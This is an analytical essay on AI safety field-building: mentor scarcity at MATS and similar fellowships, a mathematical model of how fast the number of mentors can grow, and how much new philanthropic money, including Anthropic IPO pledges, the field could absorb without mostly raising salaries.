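The analysis reports impressions rather than counts, so it doesn't show how many of the 23 interviewees complained about supervision or how many juniors each thought a senior researcher could supervise. When a reader asked how well the findings of MATS's 2024 interviews had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked but he thought they were broadly right. MATS asks for donations at the end of the article, but an organisation that mostly trains juniors has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard they are to employ.

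Employers who are short of supervisors and employers who are simply choosy both reject most juniors and hire people who can work alone. To tell the two apart, someone would need to find out whether employers hire more juniors when they gain a supervisor with time to spare.

### Willing mentors and good ones

Plenty of researchers want to mentor. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS had accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. He didn't say how many people had applied, but the drop shows that MATS now has far more volunteers than it wants, and applications have been growing.

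Some people argue that mentors aren't scarce, because many researchers would happily give a promising newcomer half an hour a week. The usual reply is that fellowships provide this kind of mentoring for only a few months, while research taste may take years to develop. A willing mentor may also lack the experience to teach it. SPAR, which runs three-month research projects, lets junior graduate students and MATS fellows act as mentors if the project is close to their own research. These mentors can probably help with code and experiments, and may have more time to do so than a senior researcher, but they are less likely to know whether the research question is worth asking.

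The 27% is a poor measure of how many good mentors there are. MATS relies on a committee of experts who mainly judge applicants' research agendas, so it may reject someone who teaches well but works on a question the committee thinks unimportant. Critics in the same discussion think it also accepts mentors it should reject. One wrote that MATS had dropped nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and replaced them with people working on easier, useless ones. Another thought the typical fellow had become worse over the last few cohorts and often couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk.

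Kidd disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings of fellows, fellows' coding scores and their success in finding jobs had all risen, and that the critics were noticing a move from theory towards experiments. Those measures are good evidence that fellows have become better at the work employers want. They don't show whether mentors are teaching them to choose the right problems, because people who disagree about which problems matter will also disagree about who is a good mentor.

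### Mentoring places and jobs

Some fellowship programmes reportedly don't fill all their places, even though 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish fellowships in 2026. This suggests that mentors' time isn't the only limit on fellowships. A programme might leave a place empty because it can't find a good enough applicant, or because reviewers lack the time to recognise one. A mentor who expects to lose time on a weak fellow may also prefer an empty place. MATS has said it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

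Money has also been the limit at times. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford to give most mentors as many fellows as they had asked for. It funded about 18 more fellows by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. More funding at that point would have immediately increased the amount of supervised research.

The field can supply the mentor time that fellowships need. If 2,250 fellows each take two hours of a mentor's time a week for 12 weeks, that comes to 54,000 hours, or about 30 people working full-time for a year. But if all those fellows got jobs and needed the same weekly supervision for 45 weeks a year, it would take more than 110 full-time mentors, and anyone who still couldn't work alone would need supervision again the following year.

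Most of these fellows are unlikely to find jobs in the field that quickly. *AI safety undervalues founders* puts the growth in working researchers at 25% a year. At that rate, a field of 2,000 researchers would add 500 in a year, plus replacements for those who leave. Fewer people compete for these jobs than there are fellowship places, because some fellows are not looking for a job yet and others take more than one fellowship. MATS's record is much better. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of its alumni had found permanent work in AI safety, including some who do independent research on grants. But those alumni finished over several years. MATS also has a strong reputation, so other programmes may place a smaller share of their fellows.

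Kidd also mentioned managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 reports, and believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Teams this large are possible if most members need little supervision, so they don't show that a senior researcher can guide more than a few newcomers. Eighteen newcomers who each needed three hours a week would take up 54 hours, while 18 experienced people who each needed half an hour would take up nine. Employers told MATS they were looking for people who need little supervision. Kidd brought up these teams to explain why companies want people who can quickly become managers themselves, and why they ask whether a new hire is worth the extra management.

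### Making a mentor's time go further

A research manager can take over some of a mentor's work. MATS tested this in autumn 2023 with the fellows of Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. A staff member met each fellow weekly to ask how the project was going and what was holding it up, then sent Perez a report. He said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

In the winter programme that followed, about 15 mentors estimated how much research managers had helped them. The median estimates were four extra productive hours and 10% more accomplished. Four hours over the ten-week programme is 24 minutes a week, a fifth of the time needed to take another fellow, since a typical fellow took two hours a week.

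Research managers seem to have improved supervision more than they increased the number of people a mentor could take. More than half of the mentors said they probably wouldn't have given fellows the extra help themselves, so the research managers weren't saving those mentors time. One mentor said the meetings brought up small problems that they would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. Nature (2025) similarly recommends that academics hold short, regular check-ins, which can save time by catching problems early. Research managers can't fully replace mentors, though, and 40% of mentors who had a research manager thought the manager would be better at the job with more research experience.

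Group meetings save mentors time. Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, meets his MATS fellows together for an hour a week and arranges individual meetings when needed. Meeting four fellows together takes an hour instead of four, but each of them gets less of his attention. One mentor in the winter 2023–24 programme switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on complaints from the fellows.

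Mentors can also share fellows. In the largest group of mentors at MATS, which includes researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, each project has a main mentor who makes the important decisions, and some projects have co-mentors who join meetings as needed. This is one reason MATS could have 100 mentors for only 120 fellows in summer 2026, compared with roughly 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. Academics share mentoring in a similar way. NERDS, Sinatra's research group in Copenhagen, is fairly big itself but has several mentors who aren't too busy.

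Fellows also help each other. Some MATS projects hold daily meetings without a mentor. In winter 2023–24, 38% of fellows thought mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the others chose their peers. One fellow whose mentor was barely involved said they got enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager. Peers can find a bug or question a weak argument, but they are less useful when nobody in the group knows whether a result matters.

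Neel Nanda has mentored more newcomers than most senior researchers, with about 60 MATS fellows so far. In winter 2023–24, he took 30 people through several weeks of online lectures, reading groups and research in pairs, then chose ten for the main programme. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that in a later round, eight to ten of the people he didn't choose still wrote papers with his help, and five found other mentors at MATS. The main programme is smaller because he can lecture to 30 people as easily as to ten, but guiding projects takes more time for each person.

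## How fast the number of mentors can grow

New mentors come mainly from earlier trainees. Joseph Bloom was a fellow under Neel Nanda in the winter 2023–24 programme at MATS, later mentored at another fellowship, LASR, and now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The shortage of mentors could ease within a few years if many trainees follow a path like his. If few do, or if it takes them a decade, premise 3 holds and the supply of senior researchers' time grows slowly however much funders spend.

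### A model of mentor growth

Suppose alignment research has 100 mentors and each trains two newcomers a year. One newcomer in ten becomes a mentor, three years after starting, and 5% of mentors stop mentoring each year. With steady growth, the number of mentors rises by about 10% a year. This year's new mentors started training three years ago, when the field had about 74 mentors. Those mentors trained about 149 people that year, of whom 15 are becoming mentors now, while five existing mentors stop. If newcomers became mentors immediately, the field would gain 20 mentors this year and lose five, for growth of 15%.

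To write this in symbols, let *M*(*t*) be the number of mentors in year *t*. Each mentor trains *k* people a year, a share *f* of them become mentors after *L* years, and a fraction *d* of mentors leave each year. The number of mentors then changes at the rate

*M*′(*t*) = *f k M*(*t* − *L*) − *d M*(*t*)

If mentors increase at a steady continuous rate *r*, there were *M*(*t*)*e*^(−*rL*) of them *L* years ago. Substituting this and dividing by *M*(*t*) gives

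*r* + *d* = *f k e*^(−*rL*)

The left side is the number of new mentors the field needs each year, per existing mentor, to replace those who leave and still grow at rate *r*. The right side is the number that training supplies. With *k* = 2 and *d* = 0.05, the growth rates are:

| Share of trainees who become mentors | Three years to become a mentor | One year to become a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 13% |
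| 30% | 24% | 37% |

These are continuous rates, so 24% compounds to 27% over a full year and 37% to 44%.

In the top-left case, training takes three years and 10% of trainees become mentors. Cutting training to one year adds three percentage points to growth, while tripling the share who become mentors adds 14. Faster training only makes the same few mentors available sooner, and at a 10% share even instant training would not raise growth above 15%. Shortening training helps more when the share is higher. At 30%, the same cut from three years to one adds 13 points.

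Keeping existing mentors helps too. If none left, growth in the first case would be 13%, the same as with one-year training. If 10% left each year instead of 5%, it would be 6.5%.

Doubling the number of trainees per mentor has the same effect as doubling the share of trainees who become mentors, but only if trainees in larger groups do equally well. If a mentor goes from two trainees to four, but the trainees become mentors half as often, growth does not increase. Xing and colleagues found a lower survival rate among scientists from big groups, which suggests this could happen.

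Trainees also need jobs in which they can learn to lead. A new organisation can employ people who would otherwise have left the field, and can give some of them a team to lead. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that training programmes and founders are the main constraints on the field's growth, and that the field pushes founders away by giving researchers more status. Bergal goes further in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. She thinks many of the people large safety organisations are about to hire would have more impact by starting or joining organisations that build the field's capacity. The field would then produce less research now but have more researchers later.

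### What the real values might be

The inputs above are illustrative. The value of *k* has the most support. At MATS's summer 2026 ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor, someone who mentored in two such programmes a year would train 2.4 people.

Nobody seems to have published the share of trainees who become mentors. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. That is a loose proxy for the share who mentor, since some founders never mentor and many mentors are employees. Three of the mentors Kidd named on The Cognitive Revolution are alumni: Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Paul Riechers of Simplex. Three out of 446 alumni is only a minimum, because he was giving examples. MATS could find the true number for its programme by comparing its lists of alumni and mentors.

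AsyncAPI's *Mentee Retention & Impact Analysis* reports that 13% of people mentored through an open-source software project went on to mentor others. Mentoring someone on familiar software is much easier than judging AI safety research ideas, so this shows only that 10% isn't an absurd guess.

Hobbhahn was a mentor by January 2026, at most three years after he joined MATS. Most fellows will probably take longer, because few arrive with as much training as he had. Counting the MATS fellows who mentor at SPAR would make *L* very short and *f* higher, but these fellows may not be able to teach research taste.

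### Recruits from outside

Experienced researchers from other fields don't have to wait *L* years. If *i* of them arrive each year for every existing mentor, and can mentor straight away, the equation becomes

*r* + *d* = *f k e*^(−*rL*) + *i*

Ten such recruits a year for every 100 mentors would raise growth in the first case from 10% to 17%, which is more than the field would gain from cutting training to one year. The number of recruits has to grow with the field to sustain that rate. Ten recruits a year add 10% to a field of 100 mentors but only 2.5% to a field of 400, so if the number stays at ten, growth falls back towards 10%. Recruits who need a mentor at first, as many mathematicians would, add less.

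MATS has wanted more senior entrants for years. At the time of *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, postdocs made up about 10% of its fellows. MATS was relying on others in the field to reach senior researchers, but doubted they were doing it. The mix doesn't seem to have changed much since. In summer 2023, 13% of fellows had a PhD, and Kidd put the figure at about 15% in early 2026.

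### How fast the field has grown

Stephen McAleese made the best-known count of the field. He listed technical AI safety organisations, looked at their websites and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each (two half-time workers count as one). His total in September 2025 was about 600, twice his estimate for 2022. That doubling works out at 26% growth a year, while a curve fitted to the years since 2010 gave 21%.

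The total is probably too low. An academic who works on technical safety objected that many people do such research in places that don't call themselves safety organisations, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes for some of the missing groups. Smaller errors make the total too high, since not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research and Apart Research is listed twice. The 21% may also be too low. McAleese's list has only one staff figure for each organisation. If he used that figure for every year since the organisation began, his curve leaves out all hiring by existing organisations.

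80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI, including in policy, grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over 1,000 in 2025, an increase of about 3,000%, or 54% a year. A field that small can grow very quickly on outside recruits alone. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, which teaches the basics of AI safety, now work full-time in the field, so either most of the field has taken a BlueDot course or the field has many more than 1,000 people.

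Nobody seems to have repeated the headcount in 2026, but published papers give a partial update. An automated classification of papers at the three main machine learning conferences found 370 on AI safety in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 it found 999 at two of them, before the third had taken place. Only about 150 of the 2026 papers had a detectable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Many academics therefore publish on safety without belonging to the community that runs the fellowships, and some could presumably mentor. But the classification is broad, and some of the papers may have little to do with the risks that concern that community.

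Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that his figure of 25% annual growth in working researchers came from McAleese's investigation, so it doesn't independently confirm McAleese's result. His other figure, 50% annual growth in applications from would-be mentors, comes from MATS. If most applicants already work in the field, applications can't grow faster than the number of researchers for long. Publicity may also keep applications rising for a while, since MATS had only recently held its first open application round for mentors.

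In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. The field would have to grow by 33% a year to become 10 times larger in that time, and by 78% a year to become 100 times larger. At 25% a year, it would be about six times larger after eight years and would take a little over ten years to become 10 times larger. At McAleese's rate of 21% a year, it would be less than five times larger after eight years.

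In the model, 27% of trainees would have to become mentors for the number of mentors to grow by 25% a year, assuming two trainees per mentor, three years of training, 5% losses and no outside recruits. Tenfold growth in eight years would require 40% to do so, or 23% if training lasted one year.

The number of MATS mentors has grown much faster than any of this. The table combines figures from MATS's programme pages, the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* and MATS's *Summer 2025*.

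| Programme | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

Between the summers of 2023 and 2026, the number of MATS mentors grew by 88% a year and the number of fellows by 26%. The difference is partly because mentors now share fellows. Mentor capacity may have grown no faster than the field as a whole.

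### Does fast growth make the field worse?

Kidd admits in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he doesn't really understand the worry about dilution. He argues that funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that forum moderators can make weak posts less visible. As a last resort, funders can slow growth by giving fewer grants. Most smart people don't work on AI safety, so newcomers might raise the field's average quality. Even if they lowered it, he would expect a larger field to do more good in total.

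His main critic in the discussion thinks filtering is much harder than this, because some people who feel they deserve the field's money and jobs work against the filter when a programme rejects them. That makes applications and other signals of talent less reliable. The critic compares this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

Kidd replied that he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants, and that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). The critic answered that one would expect acceptance rates to fall if more people were trying to game the process. Kidd agreed that the falling rate alone wasn't evidence against gaming. The critic also suspected that mentors' ratings of fellows had risen only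 because MATS had taken on more mentors who look for machine learning skill and little else.

One way to test this would be to compare the ratings that the same mentors gave to successive cohorts, but Kidd did not have that breakdown to hand. The closest substitute is the impression of someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth programmes and thought quality had gone down slightly. This alumnus said the earlier cohort had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. Some fellows they met in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most fellows in it were very concerned about it.

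Another participant's explanation was that the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years but had never had a programme to apply to. Once those people had been through MATS, later and larger cohorts inevitably included more newcomers to the subject. Kidd thinks the share of strong connectors has fallen, although their number has generally risen with the size of the programme, so he and his critics may both be right.

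Faster growth also means that researchers have less experience, on average, to pass on. If the field grows 25% a year, about half of all researchers have been in it for less than three years, even if nobody leaves. The share rises to 58% at the rate needed for tenfold growth in eight years, and to 82% at the rate needed for hundredfold growth in the same period. In that last case, the experienced researchers would struggle to teach the rest anything that takes years to learn.

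Kidd points out that AI companies have doubled or tripled in size every year without seeming to worry about dilution. But if a company's new staff build bad products, its customers will complain. Alignment organisations mostly get their feedback from funders and AI companies, so they could grow for years in an unhelpful direction before anyone noticed.

Kidd's reply works well for junior researchers but less well for mentors. A weak junior researcher can do limited damage and may not get a second grant. A mentor with poor judgement can pass it on to everyone they train, and some of those trainees will later choose and train others. A programme that lowers its standards for mentors to grow therefore takes a bigger risk than one that admits a few weak fellows.

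### Trainees who go on to build more powerful AI

Some trainees end up working on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that, of 72 survey respondents from the first four MATS programmes, 78% were doing alignment research and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. More than half of the alumni didn't answer, and people who had left alignment may have been less willing to reply. If 10% of those who didn't answer worked on capabilities, the figure for all alumni would be about 6%.

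Kidd later estimated that about 2% of all alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies. In MATS's career data, eight alumni work in safety for each one who works in capabilities. Since 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio would put 10% in capabilities, most of them presumably outside the leading companies.

In the growth model, these people are trainees who never become mentors. Whether they are a further loss depends on how much harm one extra capabilities researcher does. Defenders of the programmes argue that this harm is small, because far more people already work on capabilities than on safety. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. On MATS's figures, the programme would be harmful overall only if one capabilities researcher did more harm than eight safety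 researchers do good.

Critics dispute that the average case is what matters. A former recruiter for workshops connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, recalled that the workshops' clearest effect on any participant was to send someone to OpenAI to work on capabilities. Others argue that spreading concern about AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this may outweigh all the good it has done. The usual reply is that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the whole movement that now works on the risks.

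The two sides also disagree about who counts as a safety researcher. By Kidd's estimate, 22% of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. Some critics think this work mainly helps the companies look responsible, and would count those people as losses too. That would make it 58% of alumni retained against 32% lost, or less than two to one. But not all of the alumni at these companies are lost as mentors, since researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI supervise many of MATS's current fellows.

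## How much new funding the field can turn into research

If Coefficient Giving reaches the $1 billion it was on track for in 2026, its yearly commitments to AI safety will have grown about sixfold in two years. Over the same period, the number of researchers will have grown by 56% if Kidd's estimate of 25% a year is right. Some of the extra money pays for security work, training programmes and computing power, but the field may also be getting money faster than it can use it well.

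A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can spend per year before additional money buys much less research. Spending can keep rising after that point. Suppose alignment organisations spend $300 million a year on 600 good projects. Another $100 million buys 150 more projects, and the next $100 million buys only 40. The funders can truthfully report that they spent all $500 million, but the last 40 projects cost $2.5 million each, compared with $500,000 each for the first 600.

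### What money buys at different speeds

New funding takes effect fastest when it pays for things that already exist. An organisation can raise salaries or rent more computing power within weeks, and hire an experienced machine learning researcher within months. New fellowships take closer to a year, because a programme has to find mentors and choose fellows before the projects can start. Training a research lead from a first degree takes around five years.

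How much new funding the field can absorb therefore depends on how much notice funders give. An organisation that learns in January that it must spend $10 million by December will probably spend it on salaries, computing power and hiring people who already do similar work. If it can spread the same $10 million over five years, it can also train people.

### When extra money raises pay

If the number of researchers is fixed, extra money for hiring can only raise their pay. Suppose 100 alignment researchers earn $200,000 each, and funders raise the total salary budget from $20 million to $30 million. Employers bid against each other until the same 100 people earn $300,000 each. The field does no more research unless people work harder or stay longer because of the higher pay.

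In practice the number of researchers responds a little. Let *N* be the number of researchers and *w* their pay, and suppose that *N* rises by about *ε*% whenever *w* rises by 1%. Economists call *ε* the elasticity of supply. The total salary bill *S* is *wN*, so

*N* ∝ *w*^*ε* and *S* ∝ *w*^(1+*ε*)

If funders double the salary bill, pay rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1+*ε*)) and the number of researchers by a factor of 2^(*ε*/(1+*ε*)), where *ε* is the elasticity of the supply of researchers with respect to pay. If *ε* is 0.5, pay rises by 59% and the number of researchers by 26%. If *ε* is 3, pay rises by 19% and the number of researchers by 68%. Because training takes a long time, *ε* is small in the first year or two, when few new people can qualify, and larger over a decade.

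The economist Austan Goolsbee looked for this effect in US government spending on research and development (R&D). In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), he pointed out that most R&D spending goes to salaries. Because the supply of scientists and engineers responds little to pay, a significant fraction of any increase in spending goes into higher wages. He estimated that the usual measures of how well R&D policy works could be 30% to 50% too high. On that estimate, a programme that seemed to have paid for 130 to 150 extra experiments would have paid for only 100.

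Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Defence spending raised the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not of mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This makes it less likely that the raises had some unrelated cause. Forbes ASAP also claims that most of the money went into salaries, which is stronger than Goolsbee's own "significant fraction".

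Companies without government contracts had to pay the higher wages too, so they could afford less research. A small alignment non-profit could face the same problem if other organisations receive large grants and it doesn't. It would have to match their salaries from an unchanged budget or lose staff.

*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) criticised American policy for subsidising demand for scientists and engineers without checking whether universities would train more of them. A funder of alignment research who accepted this criticism would pay for mentors and training places as well as jobs.

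The evidence for public research funding is much better over longer periods. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied major changes in the budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. They found that more money for non-defence research led to more innovation and higher productivity in the long run, with returns of 140% to 210%. This doesn't contradict Goolsbee's result, because he found particularly large wage effects in defence-related fields. Higher pay may also have contributed to the long-run gains, since it encourages more people to train as scientists.

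Alignment organisations are also small employers, unlike the Pentagon. Hiring 200 more software engineers would hardly affect what software engineers earn across the economy. But if these organisations all wanted the same 50 people who had already led good alignment projects, they could raise those people's pay substantially. The wage effect is therefore probably small for supervised contributors and large for research leads.

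A pay rise can still be worthwhile if it brings in someone new. Suppose an organisation raises the pay of its ten researchers from $200,000 to $300,000 because it must offer that much to attract two more from industry. It spends an extra $1 million on its existing staff and $600,000 on the newcomers, so each additional researcher costs $800,000. It could save the $1 million by paying only the newcomers more, but the existing ten would probably object.

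### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen saw no dramatic increase in high-quality research and thought the doubling had made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

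Universities and medical centres had expanded and hired many young scientists whose salaries depended on grants. When the growth in funding ended in 2003, more scientists had to compete for a limited number of grants, and NIH rejected most of their applications.

Competition for grants can become much harder even if a funder never cuts its budget. Suppose a funder gives four-year grants and doubles the number of active grants from 100 to 200 over five years, growing at a steady rate. In the last year of growth it awards about 61 new grants, using both new money and money from grants that have ended. The next year its budget is flat, so it can only replace the roughly 40 grants that end. The number of new grants falls by a third in one year, just as people hired during the expansion start to need their next grant.

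We can't tell from Freeman and Van Reenen's judgement how much research American scientists would have done without the extra money. Medical research also had a large supply of trained scientists when the doubling began, which alignment research lacks. Sudden stops in funding are probably a problem for both fields. Coefficient Giving's commitments have been growing much faster than NIH's budget did. People who join alignment research on two-year grants in 2026 will need new grants in 2028, and a funder could protect them by promising some of the 2028 money now.

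### The money that may arrive

Anthropic, whose staff and founders have promised to give away much of their wealth, listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including employees' options. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November. The promised donations are mainly shares, so their value changes with the share price.

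Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a company it owns called the Public Benefit Fund. It hasn't said when the fund will start giving money away or explained in detail how it will be run. The board may add more shares if Anthropic's value rises far enough.

Anthropic employees have promised about $23 billion in shares to charity, by TechCrunch's estimate, and the company would add about $53 billion to match them. It gives three shares for each one promised by longer-serving staff and one for each promised by newer staff. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Many of them must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of the rest. Some will put shares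 into donor-advised funds, which let people donate now and choose the recipient charities later. The law sets no deadline for choosing, so the money could stay there for years.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. They may have to wait until November 2027 to sell, although they could be able to sell some shares around May. Canelakes points out that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

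Nobody knows how much of this will go to alignment research. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes charities working on poverty and animal welfare that also hope to benefit. At the price on 23 November, the fund, the employees' shares and the company's match were together worth about $144 billion. If donors gave away 5% of that each year and a tenth of their donations went to alignment, the field would get $720 million a year. That is about twice what Coefficient Giving committed to its wider AI safety programme in 2025, and it doesn't include any donations from the founders.

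Coefficient Giving is already looking for organisations that could use larger sums. In Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, it describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress". It offers a reward to anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant:

- $200,000 to $2 million, to develop an idea over nine to 18 months.
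- $2 million to $20 million, to start and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months.
- $20 million to $200 million or more, for exceptional founding teams and organisations that have already done well.

### A model with $20 billion left over

In July 2026, before the listing, a forum user called PierreChuzeville published *AI safety philanthropic capital*, which models how much money might reach the field and how much of it the field could use. It presents a scenario, not a forecast. In the main case, funding for AI safety, strictly defined, rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. The 2028 figure is 31 times the model's figure for 2025, $0.22 billion. But organisations can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028, or 4.2 times the 2025 amount. By the end of 2032, about $20 billion is unspent. The field can use a full year's funding for the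 first time in 2033, and by 2035 it could use $14.86 billion, more than twice what it receives.

The amount of money depends on when donors can sell their shares, how quickly they give away the proceeds and how much they choose to give to AI safety. The main case counts only two sources, Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a stake in OpenAI. The founders' pool is much smaller than the foundation's ($78.3 billion against $221.5 billion), but it provides more funding each year ($3.68 billion against $3.17 billion). Each year, 4.7% of the founders' pool reaches AI safety, compared with 1.4% of the foundation's. If the foundation also gave 4.7%, total yearly funding would double to about $14 billion.

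Some of these inputs already look too low. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, 43% more than the model's figure. The main case leaves out employees' donations, and Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund only in October. But the founders could still change their minds.

The amount the field can use depends on its starting capacity and how fast that capacity grows. PierreChuzeville's post calls this capacity "talent-adjusted capacity" and doesn't state a growth rate, but the results imply one. Capacity has to grow by an average of 49% a year to get from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035. To leave only $20 billion unspent, it has to grow by nearly 60% a year until 2032 and more slowly after that.

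The table shows what happens if the yearly funding and the starting capacity stay the same but capacity grows at different steady rates.

| Growth in capacity per year | First year the field can use all its new funding | Money left unspent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2037 | $38 billion |
| 35% | 2035 | $29 billion |
| 50% | 2033 | $22 billion |
| 60% | 2033 | $20 billion |

The 25% row uses Kidd's estimate for growth in the number of researchers. At that rate, the field would take four years longer to catch up and would leave almost twice as much money unspent. If capacity grew by 60% a year but donors gave half as much, the field would catch up in 2031 with $5.5 billion unspent. If donors gave the full amount but capacity started twice as high, it would also catch up in 2031, with $11 billion unspent. The unspent amount therefore depends at least as much on donors as on training.

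Capacity in dollars can also grow faster than the number of researchers if each researcher costs more. If the number of researchers grew by 25% a year and the cost of each one rose by 19% a year, the field could still reach $14.86 billion in 2035. Each researcher would then cost 3.4 times as much as in 2028. Some of the extra money could buy computing power that makes researchers more productive, and some could only raise their pay, but both count the same in a model that measures dollars spent.

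The model's starting point of $0.92 billion for 2028 is also questionable, because Coefficient Giving alone was on track to commit more than that in 2026. The difference may be mostly a matter of definition, since Coefficient Giving includes security and fieldbuilding in its total, while PierreChuzeville tries to count only strict AI safety. Commitments can also cover several years. If the average grant lasted two and a half years, $1 billion in commitments would come to $400 million a year. But if most of the $1 billion pays for useful work within the strict definition, the model's starting point is too low.

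Dividing the money by the number of researchers gives a rough check. McAleese counted about 600 technical AI safety researchers in September 2025. At 25% growth a year, there would be about 1,170 by September 2028. The model's $0.92 billion would then be nearly $800,000 per researcher, and the full $6.84 billion would be $5.8 million. Many of these researchers work for AI companies and don't need grants, so the amounts per grant-funded researcher would be higher. Even if McAleese missed half the field, $6.84 billion would be far more than the field could spend on salaries and ordinary experiments.

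### Grantmakers, founders and donors

The field may have trouble using money for reasons that have little to do with training researchers. It may, for example, have too few grantmakers. If 60 people had to give away $6.84 billion a year, each would be responsible for $114 million. If each grant were $500,000, each person would have to make 228 a year, or more than four a week, which would leave little time to evaluate each applicant. If each grant were $20 million, each person would make about six a year.

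Larger grants save grantmakers' time, but only large organisations can use them. If each organisation spent $10 million a year, the field would need more than 680 of them to spend the full amount. Only about 45 MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, and several may have co-founded the same one. On these numbers, a shortage of founders looks at least as serious as a shortage of grantmakers.

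Coefficient Giving seems to be short of both founders and the capacity to review proposals. It doesn't expect to answer every proposal for Project Tailwind, and says it may stop accepting them if too many arrive. Its statement that talent is the main constraint isn't neutral, because it also serves to attract applicants.

New founders still need researchers to hire. If the founder of a 20-person organisation was a research lead, the field has 20 posts to fill and one fewer person directing research full-time. Coefficient Giving advises some would-be founders to join an existing group or start a new team inside one, which saves the work of setting up an organisation but still leaves the 20 posts to fill.

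Another explanation is that donors wait too long to fund training. If they pay for a fellowship place a year late, any mentor it produces also arrives a year late, as do the people that mentor later trains. Funding training early therefore raises the amount the field can use later, whereas if the money arrives all at once in 2028, there will be too few people to spend it on. PierreChuzeville suggests using some of the unspent money to build capacity, which would reduce the backlog in later years but do little for 2028.

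Donors can't give away shares they aren't allowed to sell or transfer, but other funders can spend sooner because they expect those donors to give later. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has said the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to the new wealth. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff and who therefore has a commercial interest in their donations, expects people who work in AI to give more quickly than earlier donors did. KSL also quotes Kumar Garg, whose organisation connects donors with scientific projects, on how hard it is to put charitable money to use.

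Each of these problems would have different effects. If the field has too few grantmakers, good proposals will wait a long time for an answer. If it has too few founders, grantmakers will have money and time but few good proposals. If donors are too slow, grantmakers will turn down projects they would like to fund. If the field has too few trained researchers, organisations will have grants but unfilled posts. MATS's interviews support the last explanation for non-profits and companies that are hiring, but nobody has published figures showing which problem is largest across the field.

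### Safety teams that triple every year

AI companies seem able to avoid the delay. Kidd reports that Anthropic's alignment science team has been tripling every year. If money can triple a team in a year, training time can't be much of an obstacle for employers who pay enough.

A team of 75 people that tripled in a year would need 150 more, as many as a field of 600 gains in a year at 25% growth. The company could find them among researchers at other alignment organisations, recent fellows, its own engineers and people from other fields. How much the field gains depends on how many come from each group.

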